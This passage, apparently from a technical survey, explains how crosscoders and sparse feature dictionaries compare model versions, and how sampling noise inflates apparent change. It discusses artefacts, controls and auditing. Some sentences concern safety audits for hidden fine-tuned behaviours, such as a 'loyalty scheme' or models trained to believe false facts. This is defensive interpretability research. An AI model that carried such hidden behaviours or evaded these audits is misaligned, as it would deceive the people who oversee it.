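So every feature has two decoder directions, $d_i$ and $d'_i$. If the old version makes no use of a feature, $d_i$ should shrink towards zero, because any other value would only add error. Researchers therefore compare the two lengths, using the relative decoder norm:

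$$\Delta_i=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\|d'_i\|-\|d_i\|}{\max(\|d'_i\|,\|d_i\|)}\right)$$

This is 0.5 if the directions are equally long, 1 if only the new version has one, and 0 if only the old version does. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) classify features with values between 0.4 and 0.6 as shared, and those at 0.9 or above as specific to the new version. The features classified as specific to the new version include some whose old direction is up to a fifth as long as the new one.

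Because $f_i$ is the same for both versions, a crosscoder cannot represent a change in when a single feature fires. The drug dose feature that started firing on flour has to appear as two features, a shared one for doses and a new one for flour.

### How a sparsity penalty makes old features look new

The original crosscoders used an L1 penalty, which adds the following term to the reconstruction error:

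$$\lambda\sum_i f_i\,(\|d_i\|+\|d'_i\|)$$

Minder and colleagues show that this penalty can make a feature look new when the old version already had it, in two ways.

They call one of these complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept contributes a vector of length 1 to the new version's activations and 0.3 to the old version's, and the feature's activity is 1. If the decoder reconstructs a contribution of true length $a$ with length $s$, the loss is $(a-s)^2+\lambda s$, which is lowest at $s=a-\lambda/2$, or at zero if that is negative. With $\lambda=0.6$, the new version's decoder vector has length 0.7 and the old version's has length 0. The relative norm is then 1, so the feature looks entirely new. The true lengths would give 0.85, which is outside the range for new features.

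The other is latent decoupling, which the flour example can illustrate. The crosscoder ought to learn a shared feature for doses and a new-version feature for flour. It could instead learn a new-version feature that covers both doses and flour, plus an old-version feature that covers doses. Suppose all activities and direction lengths are 1. On a dose token, the first solution has one active feature with two directions, so its penalty is $1\times(1+1)=2$. The second has two active features with one direction each, so its penalty is also 2. On a flour token, both solutions have a penalty of 1. Their reconstructions are also identical, so training does not favour the first solution over the second, which would lead the developer to conclude wrongly that the chatbot had just acquired the concept of a drug dose.

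Minder and colleagues' test for both problems, latent scaling, asks how much of a supposedly new feature is already present in the old activations. For each feature it finds the multiple $\beta$ of the feature's new contribution, $f_t\,d'$ at token $t$, that best fits a set of vectors $y_t$:

$$\beta(y)=\frac{\sum_t f_t\,(d'\cdot y_t)}{\|d'\|^2\sum_t f_t^2}$$

Dividing the $\beta$ for the old activations by the $\beta$ for the new ones gives a ratio near 0 for a new feature and near 1 for one that both versions have equally. In the shrinkage example the ratio is 0.3, even though the crosscoder's direction for the old version has length zero. To tell shrinkage from decoupling, the researchers compute the ratio separately for the reconstruction errors and the reconstructions. Shrinkage leaves the missing concept in the old version's error, while decoupling leaves it in the old version's reconstruction,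 where other features supply it. A feature counts as new if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

They applied the test to the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 features in the chat-only band, and most failed the test. Their reconstruction ratios overlapped with those of ordinary shared features, and some error ratios reached about 0.5.

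They recommend replacing the penalty with a limit on the number of active features. A BatchTopK crosscoder takes a batch of $n$ tokens and keeps only the $nk$ largest values of $f_i(\|d_i\|+\|d'_i\|)$. The loss no longer penalizes a direction's length, so it doesn't push small directions to zero. The limit also discourages decoupling, which uses two active features on every dose token where one would do.

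With this crosscoder, most features in the chat-only band passed the test. The relative norm also closely tracked both ratios, with correlations of strength 0.73 for the reconstruction ratio and 0.87 for the error ratio. To check whether the features matter for behaviour, the researchers added a set of them to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then compared the predictions with the chat model's own using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Of the top 3,176 features, the half with the highest relative norms reduced the divergence by 50 per cent over nine tokens near the start of each response, and the other half reduced it by 6 per cent. In the L1 crosscoder, the features with the highest norms did no better than the rest.

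This is a convincing case against trusting relative norms from an L1 crosscoder, but it doesn't show that the BatchTopK version finds everything. With either crosscoder, adding all the features reduced the divergence over full responses by 59 per cent, and adding what the crosscoder failed to reconstruct reduced it by at least as much. About 40 per cent of the chat-only features fired mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's, so a probe set of plain text would hardly activate them.

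Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a concept the model has just learned from an old concept that now fires on different inputs. This is the most serious limitation for tracking meaning. Even the correct solution for the flour example includes a new feature. A developer could look for a shared feature with nearly the same decoder direction as the new one, which would suggest that an existing meaning has broadened. The loyalty scheme should have no such match, but nobody appears to have tested this way of sorting new features from changed ones.

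### Reserving features for each version

BatchTopK is also biased, towards features that both versions share. It selects a shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each version over an exclusive feature that reduces it by 1.0 in one, so when space is short the crosscoder will miss new concepts. Narrow fine-tunes are especially difficult because they change little outside one behaviour. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) adds a term to the training objective to favour directions that differ between the versions. On ten models fine-tuned to have particular quirks, such as believing false facts, its crosscoder found features that caused the new behaviour. It outperformed methods based on sparse autoencoders but only matched methods that use no dictionary.

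The dedicated feature crosscoder in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) reserves part of the dictionary for each model. Features reserved for model A encode and reconstruct only A's activations, those reserved for model B encode and reconstruct only B's, and the rest are shared. There is therefore no training benefit to making an exclusive feature useful to the other model.

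Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the dedicated version on artificial activations built from 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of two models. It recovered more of those 102 than a standard crosscoder did, especially when the dictionary was too small for all the concepts, but it usually produced more false positives. Some were shared concepts in a slot reserved for a single model's concepts, and others matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good tradeoff for safety audits, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one.

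They also compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, a Chinese model with a different architecture. They reserved 5 per cent of the features as exclusive and found one in Qwen that controls alignment with Chinese Communist Party narratives and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. A standard crosscoder found only a less exclusive version of the Chinese feature. To check exclusivity independently, the researchers fitted a linear map between the two models, used it to transfer each feature's direction, and had Claude judge whether steering with that direction had the same effect in both. More of the reserved features failed to transfer.

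The relative decoder norm is useless for reserved features, because the design forces it to 0 or 1. A feature may be in the new version's partition only because that partition had space. Latent scaling looks like a suitable check for a base model and its fine-tune, since it compares the feature directly with the old version's activations.

### Dictionaries that span many checkpoints

A crosscoder can have more than two decoders. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) fitted one crosscoder to 32 snapshots of Pythia-160M and another to 32 snapshots of Pythia-6.9B. Each feature has a decoder vector for every snapshot, and the vector's length shows how strongly the feature is present in that snapshot. Most features began to form around step 1,000, and once formed they lasted for more than 60 per cent of the snapshots. The crosscoders reconstructed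 each snapshot about as well as a dictionary trained on that snapshot alone.

Around step 1,000, most features also rotated until they were nearly at right angles to their earlier directions, so matching features by decoder direction would have lost track of them. The crosscoder can follow them because it identifies a feature by its shared activity, but this relies on the feature keeping the same firing pattern. Ge and colleagues argue that the training objective discourages merging unrelated features, since their different firing patterns would make the reconstruction worse. They did find a few very active concepts split into several features with similar meanings and directions but slightly different firing patterns. This complicates monitoring, because a concept whose firing has changed a little could be split in the same way.

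*Learning to Read Out* applies the idea to weights instead of activations. A model's final matrix has one row for every token in its vocabulary, so each checkpoint gives a vector per token, much as each decade gives a vector per word. *Learning to Read Out* fits one dictionary to all these rows at 32 checkpoints. Each token has the same code at every checkpoint. A feature counts as active at a checkpoint only if its value in the code, times the length of its direction at that checkpoint, exceeds a threshold, so features can switch on and off. The dictionaries explained 81 to 92 per cent of the variance in four models. For Pythia-160M, they also reconstructed checkpoints left out of the fitting nearly as well as those used in it. The method needs no probe set, but it covers only the last step of the computation and would show no change after a LoRA fine-tune that freezes the final matrix.

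The main drawback is size. Ge and colleagues' largest crosscoder for Pythia-160M has 98,304 features, with separate encoder and decoder weights for 768 coordinates at each of 32 snapshots, or about 4.8 billion weights in total. That is thirty times as many as the model has. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) proposes following decoder directions in the same way across a series of fine-tunes, but the developer would have to refit the crosscoder for each new version and match the refitted features to the old ones. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) fitted crosscoders to pairs and triplets of checkpoints, and found that checkpoints further apart in training left more features that never activated and slightly worse reconstructions.

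### Dictionaries for the change itself

A developer who wants to study only what an update added could fit a dictionary to the differences $x'-x$. Prasanth K (2026), in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, did this for four LoRA fine-tunes of Gemma 2 9B at six layers each. On new text, these dictionaries' errors were 34 to 65 per cent of the size of the differences. A public dictionary for the base model, given the same differences, had errors larger than the differences in all 24 cases. Prasanth K concludes that safety audits using base dictionaries may miss much of what an adapter does.

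The comparison is unfair to the base dictionary, which learned to encode whole activations rather than differences between them. Suppose one of its features has an offset of −5, and its weighted sum rises from 8 to 10 after the update. Encoding the two activations separately gives activities of 3 and 5, which preserves the increase of 2. Encoding the difference gives $2-5=-3$, which the encoder sets to zero. A fairer test would encode each version's activations separately and subtract the reconstructions, as in the ratio suggested earlier for checking whether a dictionary accounts for a change.

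Prasanth K also compared decoder directions. On average, the best match for an adapter feature among the 16,384 base features had a cosine of only 0.071. Prasanth K compares this with about zero, the expected cosine for a single pair of random directions, but the best of 16,384 random directions in 3,584 dimensions should reach about 0.067. The adapter features are therefore about as close to the base features as random vectors would be. The low cosines are consistent with the adapter features representing something new, but also with many of them having hardly moved from their random starting points.

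### Choosing a method

The developer should still start with the frozen dictionary to check old labels, because the alternatives all introduce differences of their own. A BatchTopK crosscoder with latent scaling is the best-supported method for looking for something new, such as the loyalty scheme. Retraining makes more sense for a long series of closely spaced checkpoints, and matching makes more sense when the dictionaries already exist.

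| Method | What it can detect | What it treats as the same feature | Cost | Typical false positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from previous weights | Gradual changes in direction or in the text that activates a feature | The same number | A short retraining per version, or four for the stage-wise method | A reused number that looks like a change of meaning |
| Matching separate dictionaries | Features that appear or vanish, and moderate changes in firing | Firing patterns that correlate above a threshold | A full training run per version, plus correlations between all pairs | A death and a birth produced by the random start or the threshold |
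| Joint dictionary | Features much stronger in one version, and changes in direction | One activity value for all versions | One large dictionary, refitted for each added version | An old or broadened feature that looks new |

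## Why rare and many-sided items appear to change more

Rare words tend to get higher change scores than common ones, and among words of similar frequency, those with more senses tend to score higher. Hamilton and colleagues presented both patterns in 2016 as laws of language change. In 2017, Dubossarsky and colleagues found nearly the same patterns in text where no word could have changed. Feature dictionaries contain many rare features, so a similar artefact could fill the top of a developer's list of most-changed features with rare ones after any update.

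### The laws of conformity and innovation

Some words change meaning much more readily than others. "Cat" has kept its meaning since Proto-Germanic, while "cast" has come to mean moulding metal, a group of actors and a hardened bandage. To find out what distinguishes words that change more, Hamilton and colleagues computed the cosine distance between each word's vectors in consecutive decades, in all six of their text collections. They left out function words and words that occurred 500 times or fewer in either decade.

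Dictionaries disagree about how many senses a word has, so Hamilton and colleagues used the variety of a word's contexts as a stand-in for polysemy (having several senses). They linked two words if they occurred together more often than chance would predict. For each word, they then computed the share of pairs among its linked words that were also linked to each other. "Mail" and "letter" both occur near "postage" and near each other, so "postage" has a high share and a low polysemy score. "Yet", "even" and "still" were among the highest scorers. They occur in many contexts but are hardly the English words with the most senses, and the researchers acknowledge that the measure is biased towards them.

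They then fitted this regression to every word $w$ and decade $t$:

$$\tilde\Delta_{w,t}=\beta_f\log f_{w,t}+\beta_d\log d_{w,t}+\beta_t+z_w+\varepsilon_{w,t}$$

Here $\tilde\Delta$ is the logarithm of the change score, rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. $f$ is the word's frequency and $d$ is its polysemy score. $\beta_t$ is a constant for each decade, and $z_w$ is an offset for each word that accounts for repeated measurements of the same word. $\varepsilon$ is the remaining error.

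The frequency coefficient $\beta_f$ was negative in every collection, ranging from −1.24 to −0.30. Frequent words therefore change more slowly, a pattern called the law of conformity. The polysemy coefficient $\beta_d$ was always positive, ranging from 0.08 to 0.53, so words with more senses change faster, which is called the law of innovation. Because both sides of the regression are logarithms, change is proportional to a negative power of frequency and a positive power of polysemy.

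The law of innovation, which says that polysemous words change faster, depends heavily on the regression. Frequent words change slowly and also occur in more varied contexts (the correlations ranged from 0.45 to 0.8), so polysemous words might be expected to change slowly too. They seemed to change faster only after Hamilton and colleagues used the regression to control for frequency.

Hamilton and colleagues suggested that rare words may change more because people are more likely to misuse them in new ways, or less willing to accept new uses of common words. They also suggested that polysemous words tend to have rare senses, which may be unstable for the same reasons.

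Hamilton and colleagues knew that noise could produce a frequency effect. Compressing tables of co-occurrence counts into word vectors makes frequent words look more stable, because their counts contain less sampling error. They therefore used skip-gram vectors and started each decade's training from the previous decade's vectors. A rare word then gets few updates and tends to stay near its old position, so they thought the bias might even make frequent words look less stable. This argument is reasonable, but they did not test it on text in which word meanings had not changed.

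### Nearly the same laws in shuffled text

Dubossarsky and colleagues ran such a test. They took 10 million five-word snippets of English fiction from each year of the twentieth century and grouped them by decade. One control was the collection described earlier, in which they shuffled the snippets across decades. For the other, they drew 30 random samples of 10 million snippets from a set of 250 million, all from 1999. Words don't change their meaning between two samples from the same year, so any differences between these samples are noise.

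They replicated the analysis for the 10,000 most frequent words, using compressed count vectors of 300 numbers:

| | Real decades | Shuffled decades |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between frequency and change | −0.748 | −0.747 |
| Variance explained by frequency | 67% | 56% |
| Variance explained by frequency and polysemy | 68% | 60% |
| Polysemy coefficient | 0.43 | 0.40 |

Frequency predicted "change" almost as well in the shuffled text as in the real text. Polysemy added only one percentage point of explained variance in the real text and four in the shuffled text, with almost the same coefficient in both.

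In the samples from 1999, the correlation between frequency and change was −0.915 with raw co-occurrence counts. Weighting the counts by how far they exceeded chance weakened it to −0.295, but compressing the weighted counts to 300 numbers per word brought it back to −0.793, because the compression distorted the vectors of rare words more than those of common ones.

A small effect remained for each law. With weighted but uncompressed counts, frequency explained 8 per cent of the variance in the real text and none in the shuffled text. Adding polysemy raised these figures to 9 and 4 per cent. The polysemy coefficient was positive in the real text and negative in the shuffled text, so noise of this kind cannot explain its sign, but the effect is tiny. A third law, which Dubossarsky and other colleagues proposed in 2015, held that words for typical members of a category, such as "robin" for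 birds, change less than words for less typical members, such as "parrot". This law held up somewhat better against the shuffled control, but the effect was much weaker than they had reported.

Dubossarsky and colleagues report in a footnote that skip-gram vectors gave similar results on the samples from 1999. This counts against Hamilton and colleagues' defence, which was based on starting training from earlier vectors. However, the footnote gives no figures and does not mention whether training on each sample started that way.

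### How sampling noise produces both laws

A simple model shows why a rare word appears to change. Suppose a word's meaning is fixed, and each time it occurs we record one context word. Context word $i$ has probability $p_i$, which is the same in both periods. After $n$ occurrences in each period, we have two count vectors, $x$ and $y$. Write $S=\sum_i p_i^2$. The two samples are independent, so their expected dot product is

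$$E[x\cdot y]=n^2S$$

The expected squared length of either vector is larger, because the variance of each count, $np_i(1-p_i)$, adds to it:

$$E\big[\|x\|^2\big]=n^2S+n(1-S)$$

Dividing the first by the second gives the approximate cosine, and subtracting that from one gives the expected distance:

$$E[\text{distance}]\approx 1-\frac{n^2S}{n^2S+n(1-S)}=\frac{1}{1+n/c},\qquad c=\frac{1-S}{S}$$

The constant $c$ measures the variety of the word's contexts. If a word has $K$ equally likely context words, then $S=1/K$ and $c=K-1$. A word with 51 context words therefore has $c=50$. A word with two equally common senses, each with its own 51 context words, has $c=101$. These are their expected distances when neither word has changed at all:

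| Occurrences in each period | One sense ($c=50$) | Two senses ($c=101$) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 500 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 5,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

When $n$ is much larger than $c$, the formula is close to $c/n$. The distance is then inversely proportional to frequency and proportional to the variety of contexts, so noise alone produces a power law of the same form as Hamilton and colleagues'. Their minimum of 500 occurrences limits this effect, but a word that occurs 500 times still has about nine times the expected distance of one that occurs 5,000 times.

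Dubossarsky and colleagues prove more generally that, for any vectors of length 1, the expected cosine distance between two independent samples of the same word equals the total variance of the vector's entries, so it is zero only if there is no noise. For count vectors, they show that the expected distance is smaller for more frequent words and, under fairly mild conditions, larger for words with more senses.

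Noise can also make a word that changed rank below one that did not. If the true cosine between a word's contexts in the two periods is $\rho$, the measured cosine is roughly $\rho/(1+c/n)$, where $n$ is the number of occurrences and $c$ is a constant that grows with the noise. With $c = 50$, a common word with 5,000 occurrences and a true distance of 0.30 has a measured distance of about 0.31. An unchanged word with 50 occurrences has a measured distance of 0.50 and ranks above it.

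The model assumes that occurrences are independent, which is optimistic. A rare surname might occur 40 times in one novel and nowhere else, and those 40 occurrences are much weaker evidence of its general use than 40 from different books would be. Shuffling snippets spreads the novel's uses across all the decades, so the shuffled text probably contains less noise of this kind than the real text. Some of the gap between 67 and 56 per cent could therefore be noise too.

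### What remains of the laws

Rettenmeier (2020) defends the law of conformity in *Word Embeddings*. Rettenmeier trained word vectors 32 times on each of twenty decades of American English, then aligned and averaged the 32 sets to reduce the randomness of training. As a control, Rettenmeier pooled the texts and split them at random into twenty batches. With averaged word2vec vectors, frequency explained 31 per cent of the variance in change scores for the real decades and none for the random batches. The figures were 62 and 25 per cent for GloVe, a method based on counts, and 35 and 8 per cent for fastText, which builds vectors from parts of words.

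Even a single run of word2vec gave 30 per cent for the real decades and only 7 per cent for the control. This supports Hamilton and colleagues' preference for skip-gram vectors and is hard to reconcile with the footnote, though the texts and training procedures differed. The remaining gap could partly reflect changes in which texts mention a rare word, rather than in what the word means. Rettenmeier did not test the law of innovation, because Dubossarsky and colleagues had found that polysemy added so little.

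*Words are Malleable* (2017) compares how political parties used words in the British parliament during the Thatcher years. It finds a strong conformity effect but no strong innovation effect. Because the paper compares parties rather than periods, the conformity effect can't be due to common words resisting change over time. Parties may really differ more in how they use rare words, but sampling noise would produce the same pattern.

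In 2018, Kutuzov and colleagues considered it an open question whether the laws exist. Rettenmeier's results make it likely that a weaker law of conformity holds, at least for American English. There is much less evidence for the law of innovation.

### Which features survive training

Stecher and colleagues found a pattern in features similar to the law of conformity. They applied the matching procedure described earlier to four layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M at seven checkpoints. They counted only features that were active on at least 100 of their 20,000 test tokens (0.5 per cent).

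The study divided the features present at step 1,000 into quarters by firing entropy, which is higher when a feature's activity is spread over more tokens. In the smaller model, 43 per cent of the top quarter survived to the end of training at step 143,000, compared with 0.6 per cent of the bottom quarter. In the larger model, the figures were 38 and 0.4 per cent.

The broadest features lasted longest. A law of innovation would predict the opposite if breadth were the same as having many senses. But firing entropy mixes breadth with frequency. On the usual definition, a feature equally active on $m$ tokens has entropy $\log m$, whether those tokens are all the same word or all different. Separating breadth from frequency would require a regression like Hamilton and colleagues', with both firing rate and a measure of token variety.

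Gerasimov and colleagues measured the variety of tokens that activate each feature, in dictionaries fitted to a single unchanged model. Features that failed to reappear in other dictionaries tended to respond to a narrower range of tokens. This is the opposite of the law of innovation, which holds that words with more meanings change faster. But these features also fired less often, so their rarity may explain the result.

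The long-lived features in Stecher and colleagues' study seem to matter for prediction. Removing all 49 from the larger model increased its loss by 0.52, while removing 49 broad features that had not lasted increased it by 0.14. In the smaller model the increases were 0.90 and 0.57, with overlapping margins of error. But not all the long-lived features were recognisable concepts. In the smaller model, nearly all the increase in loss came from removing 19 that were hard to interpret, many of which responded to things like fragments of unusual characters. Removing the 32 with clearer labels had almost no effect.

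The long-lived features' firing patterns settled long before their decoder directions. At step 1,000, the directions were still almost as different from the final ones as random directions would be. When the researchers put the step-1,000 directions into the smaller model's final dictionary, the loss rose by 0.96, about as much as when they removed the features. They predict that fine-tuning will rotate the directions but preserve what the features respond to. Nobody seems to have tested this prediction.

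The difference in stability between firing and direction may be smaller than it looks. Stecher and colleagues chose the long-lived features because their firing patterns matched from one checkpoint to the next, which guaranteed some stability in firing but not in direction. A rotation of the whole coordinate system during pre-training, of the kind McCann's results suggest, would also make the early directions useless in the final dictionary, even if each feature kept its place relative to the others.

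Short dictionary training may also have contributed. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, reconstruction error levelled off long before dictionaries with different random starts agreed on their directions. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* describes dictionaries trained with little computation whose reconstruction seemed to have converged, although their directions were barely more similar than random ones. Stecher and colleagues trained each dictionary on very few tokens, about 256,000 (4,000 batches of 64). However, the amount of dictionary training was the same at every checkpoint, so short training alone cannot explain why the cosines with the final directions rose from one checkpoint to the next.

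### Whether matching noise could produce the gap

The survival rates of 43 per cent for broad features and 0.6 per cent for narrow ones compound the results of five successive transitions, because a feature had to be matched at every one to count as a survivor. If the chance of a match is $q$ each time, the chance of surviving is $q^5$. Survival of 43 per cent corresponds to a $q$ of about 0.84, and 0.6 per cent to about 0.36. Failed matches would explain the whole result if, with no change in the model, matching succeeded 84 per cent of the time for broad features and 36 per cent for narrow ones.

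Matching does work better for features that fire often. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that researchers should routinely check whether features recur across training runs. An earlier version of the paper, *Position* (2025), compares dictionaries that differ only in their random start, all fitted to the same layer of Pythia-160M using 500 million tokens. The last column below multiplies the firing rates by that amount of text:

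| Firings per million tokens | Features | Average cosine with match | Firings during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.514 | 50–1,200 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.742 | 1,200–27,000 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.837 | 27,000–600,000 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.888 | 0.6–13 million |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.964 | 13–296 million |

*Position* explains this with experiments on artificial data. When a dictionary is too small for all the concepts in the data, training gives a disproportionate share of its features to common concepts. That leaves too few features for the rare concepts, and different training runs use them for different ones.

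How much of the survival gap this could explain depends on whether the firing-rate column or the column counting firings in training better predicts how reliable matches are. Stecher and colleagues' narrowest features fired on 0.5 per cent of tokens, or 5,000 per million. That rate puts them in the last two rows, where the cosines differ by less than 0.1. But a feature with that rate fires only about 1,280 times in 256,000 tokens of training, which puts it on the border between the first two rows, where matches are much less reliable.

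The amount of training affects whether features match across runs. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that, among features that matched in both other runs or in neither, the share that matched in both rose from 15 per cent after 50 million tokens to 76 per cent after a billion.

Firing rate only partly explains why some features recur and others don't. Gerasimov and colleagues found that features that almost never reappeared fired on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 per cent for those that almost always did. But Paulo and Belrose also found a significant number of unmatched features that fired more often than features shared by all their dictionaries. In the neighbour-crowding experiments, firing rate alone predicted whether a feature would recur with an AUC of only 0.61, where 0.5 is chance.

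Stecher and colleagues repeated their analysis with new random starts. The number of long-lived features varied by at most 12 per cent, and broad features always made up at least 70 per cent of them. This shows that the pattern is reproducible, but it doesn't rule out a bias in matching, which would also recur in each run.

The importance of the long-lived features does not rule out noise either. In the unchanged model that Gerasimov and colleagues studied, the features that matched reliably were also more important for prediction, even when the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one to compensate for the unstable features' lower activity.

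A better test would fit two dictionaries to the same checkpoint, match their features by firing pattern, and report the success rate for each quarter of the features, ranked by firing entropy. If narrow features matched 36 per cent of the time, noise could account for their disappearance. If they matched 80 per cent of the time, about a third should have survived five transitions, and the observed 0.6 per cent would be strong evidence that the model had really replaced them. *Null-step control for SAE feature drift* applies the same logic by retraining a dictionary on an unchanged model. Until someone runs the test for each quarter, matching noise seems likely to inflate the gap but unlikely to produce all of it.

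### What identical inputs remove

Most of the artefact seen with words disappears when the dictionary is frozen and the probe set is fixed. If the model has not changed, each feature has the same activity on the same token in both runs, so its change score is zero however rarely it fires. An unchanged word with 50 occurrences in each period had an expected distance of 0.50 because the two periods supplied different samples of text, whereas both runs here use the same sample. The random start and the fitted rotation no longer contribute either, because the developer fits neither a second dictionary nor an alignment.

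However, the scores of rare features are still less precise once the model does change. Suppose an update makes every feature stop firing on a random 20 per cent of the inputs that used to activate it. A feature with 1,000 firings in the probe set will almost always show a loss between 16 and 24 per cent. A feature with 10 firings has a 12 per cent chance of losing at least four of them, and an 11 per cent chance of losing none. If the dictionary has 5,000 features with 10 firings each, about 600 of them will seem to have lost 40 per cent or more. Those 600 will fill the top of a list ranked by change, although the update affected every feature equally.

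The cutoff for activity could also exaggerate how much rare features change. Huang and colleagues' paraphrasing experiments showed that rare features are especially likely to drop out when the text changes slightly. A slight change in the model could have the same effect, so rare features could lose more firings than common ones even if the underlying activations move by the same amount. Saving the encoder's scores from before the cutoff, as suggested earlier, would also help with this.

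Refitting the dictionary brings back the noise of the random start, which a fixed probe set cannot remove.

Running both versions of the model on identical inputs stops a many-sided feature's varied contexts from adding sampling noise, but those contexts can still dilute a real change. A feature that fires only on drug doses loses all its firings if an update stops it from responding to them, whereas a feature that fires equally often on ten kinds of input loses only 10 per cent if it stops responding to one. A developer who relies on the overall score could miss the second change, even if the alarm was meant to monitor the kind of input that was lost. Scoring each kind separately avoids this, as long as the probe set contains enough examples of each.

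### Comparing features with similar firing rates

Since rare features have noisier scores, a developer should compare each feature with others that fire about as often. The simplest way is to count each feature's firings on the probe set in the old version, find the 200 or so features with the closest counts, and compute the median of their change scores and their typical deviation from it. The adjusted score is

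$$\text{adjusted score}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{median of similar features}}{\text{typical deviation of similar features}}$$

The firing counts should come from the old version because an update that broadens a feature also makes it fire more often, so the new counts would place it among more common features. Using the 200 features nearest in firing rate is safer than using fixed ranges, since some ranges contain very few features (only 33 in the highest range in *Position*).

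For example, the pharmacy chatbot might have a rare feature for snakebite antidotes as well as the common one for drug doses:

| Feature | Score | Median of similar features | Typical deviation | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snakebite antidotes | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| Drug doses | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 4.5 |

The antidote feature has a higher raw score than the drug dose feature, but its score is typical for features that fire about as often, so the drug dose feature is the better one to examine first.

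For refitted dictionaries, it would also help to match features by how crowded their surroundings are. *Neighbor Crowding* measures crowding as the average cosine between a feature's decoder direction and those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Crowding predicted with an AUC of 0.816 whether a feature would recur, and did about equally well among features with similar firing rates. Crowded features recurred more often, although the researchers had expected isolated features to be more reliable. Dividing a dictionary of 16,384 features into ten groups by firing rate, and each of those into three by crowding, would still leave about 546 features per group.

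The adjustment can hide real changes. If the developer fine-tunes the chatbot on toxicology, hundreds of rare medical features may change together. This raises the median for rare features, so none of them stands out. The developer could reduce this problem by calculating the median and deviation from features unrelated to the fine-tune, or avoid it by using a no-change control instead.

Adjusted scores also cannot show whether rare features really change more, because the adjustment removes any such tendency along with the noise. To test this, the developer would follow Dubossarsky and colleagues by regressing the raw scores on the logarithm of firing rate, once for the real update and once for a no-change control, and comparing the slopes. This works for refitted dictionaries but not for a frozen one, because the control needs some noise, and with a frozen dictionary every control score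 is zero.

Some features fire too rarely for any adjustment to help. *Neighbor Crowding* leaves out features that fire fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens. This is sensible for research, but a developer may need to monitor a rare feature because it detects something dangerous. A feature that fires once in 100,000 tokens needs about 10 million tokens of ordinary text to reach 100 firings.

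Searching for text on which the old version fires takes much less compute, but it shows only where the feature has stopped firing. It misses text on which only the new version fires. The developer therefore also needs to search with the new version, then run both sets of results through both versions.

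## Measuring how much change appears when nothing has changed

Comparing a feature with others that fire about as often shows whether its score is unusual, but some features will have unusual scores even if an update changed no meanings. A control in which nothing has changed shows how large those scores can get. For words, shuffling the texts across decades was enough. When two models are compared, noise can also come from the probe inputs, the dictionary's random start, the dictionary's training text and the fine-tuning run, and a control measures only the noise from the sources it varies.

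### What each control varies

| Control | Noise it measures | What it leaves uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|
| A second sample of probe inputs | The choice of inputs | Dictionary fitting and fine-tuning |
| A new random seed for the dictionary | The dictionary's random start | The choice of training text, and fine-tuning |
| Retraining the old dictionary on the unchanged model | Movement caused by further dictionary training | Accidents of the original fit, and fine-tuning |
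| A fine-tune on data like the original | Changes that any similar fine-tune would cause | Anything this data really teaches the model |

A second sample of inputs matters most when the two versions have to run on different text, as when the pharmacy compares this month's questions with last month's. The developer runs the old version on two separate samples and computes the usual score. A feature that fires on 1 per cent of tokens fires about 100 times in a sample of 10,000, and the counts in two such samples will differ by more than 14 about a third of the time. This assumes that tokens are independent, but tokens from one conversation tend to resemble each other, so the developer should sample whole conversations.

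A second probe set is useful after a real update, even with a frozen dictionary and identical inputs. If a feature loses 40 per cent of its firings on one set and 5 per cent on another of the same kind, neither figure is a reliable estimate.

For the seed control, the developer fits two dictionaries to the old version with different seeds and compares them as though one belonged to the new version. With the same seed and the same text in the same order, the two dictionaries would be identical apart from rounding, and the control would measure nothing. If the real comparison uses different training text for each dictionary, the control should too.

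### How much dictionaries of one model disagree

The seed control can produce a very high noise floor. Paulo and Belrose also compared two dictionaries of about 33,000 features for one layer of Pythia-160M, which shared 42 per cent of their features. A developer who mistook these for dictionaries from before and after an update would report that 58 per cent of the old features had disappeared. If a real update gave a figure of 60 per cent, that would be only two percentage points above the noise floor. Even with nine dictionaries, about 35 per cent of the features in one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

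A developer can't use these percentages as a noise floor for another dictionary. In Paulo and Belrose's experiments, the overlap fell when the dictionary had more features or allowed more of them to be active, and rose with longer training. The control therefore needs the same dictionary size, sparsity and training length as the real comparison.

A convincing label doesn't guarantee that a feature will recur. One feature in the Pythia dictionaries responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that label could pick out the text that activated the feature with 86.5 per cent accuracy. The feature it was paired with in the other dictionary responded to characters inside longer words, and their similarity was only 0.10. Labels are more informative about features that almost always or almost never recur. When Gerasimov and colleagues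 gave GPT-5 only the labels of such features, it told the two groups apart with 88 per cent accuracy.

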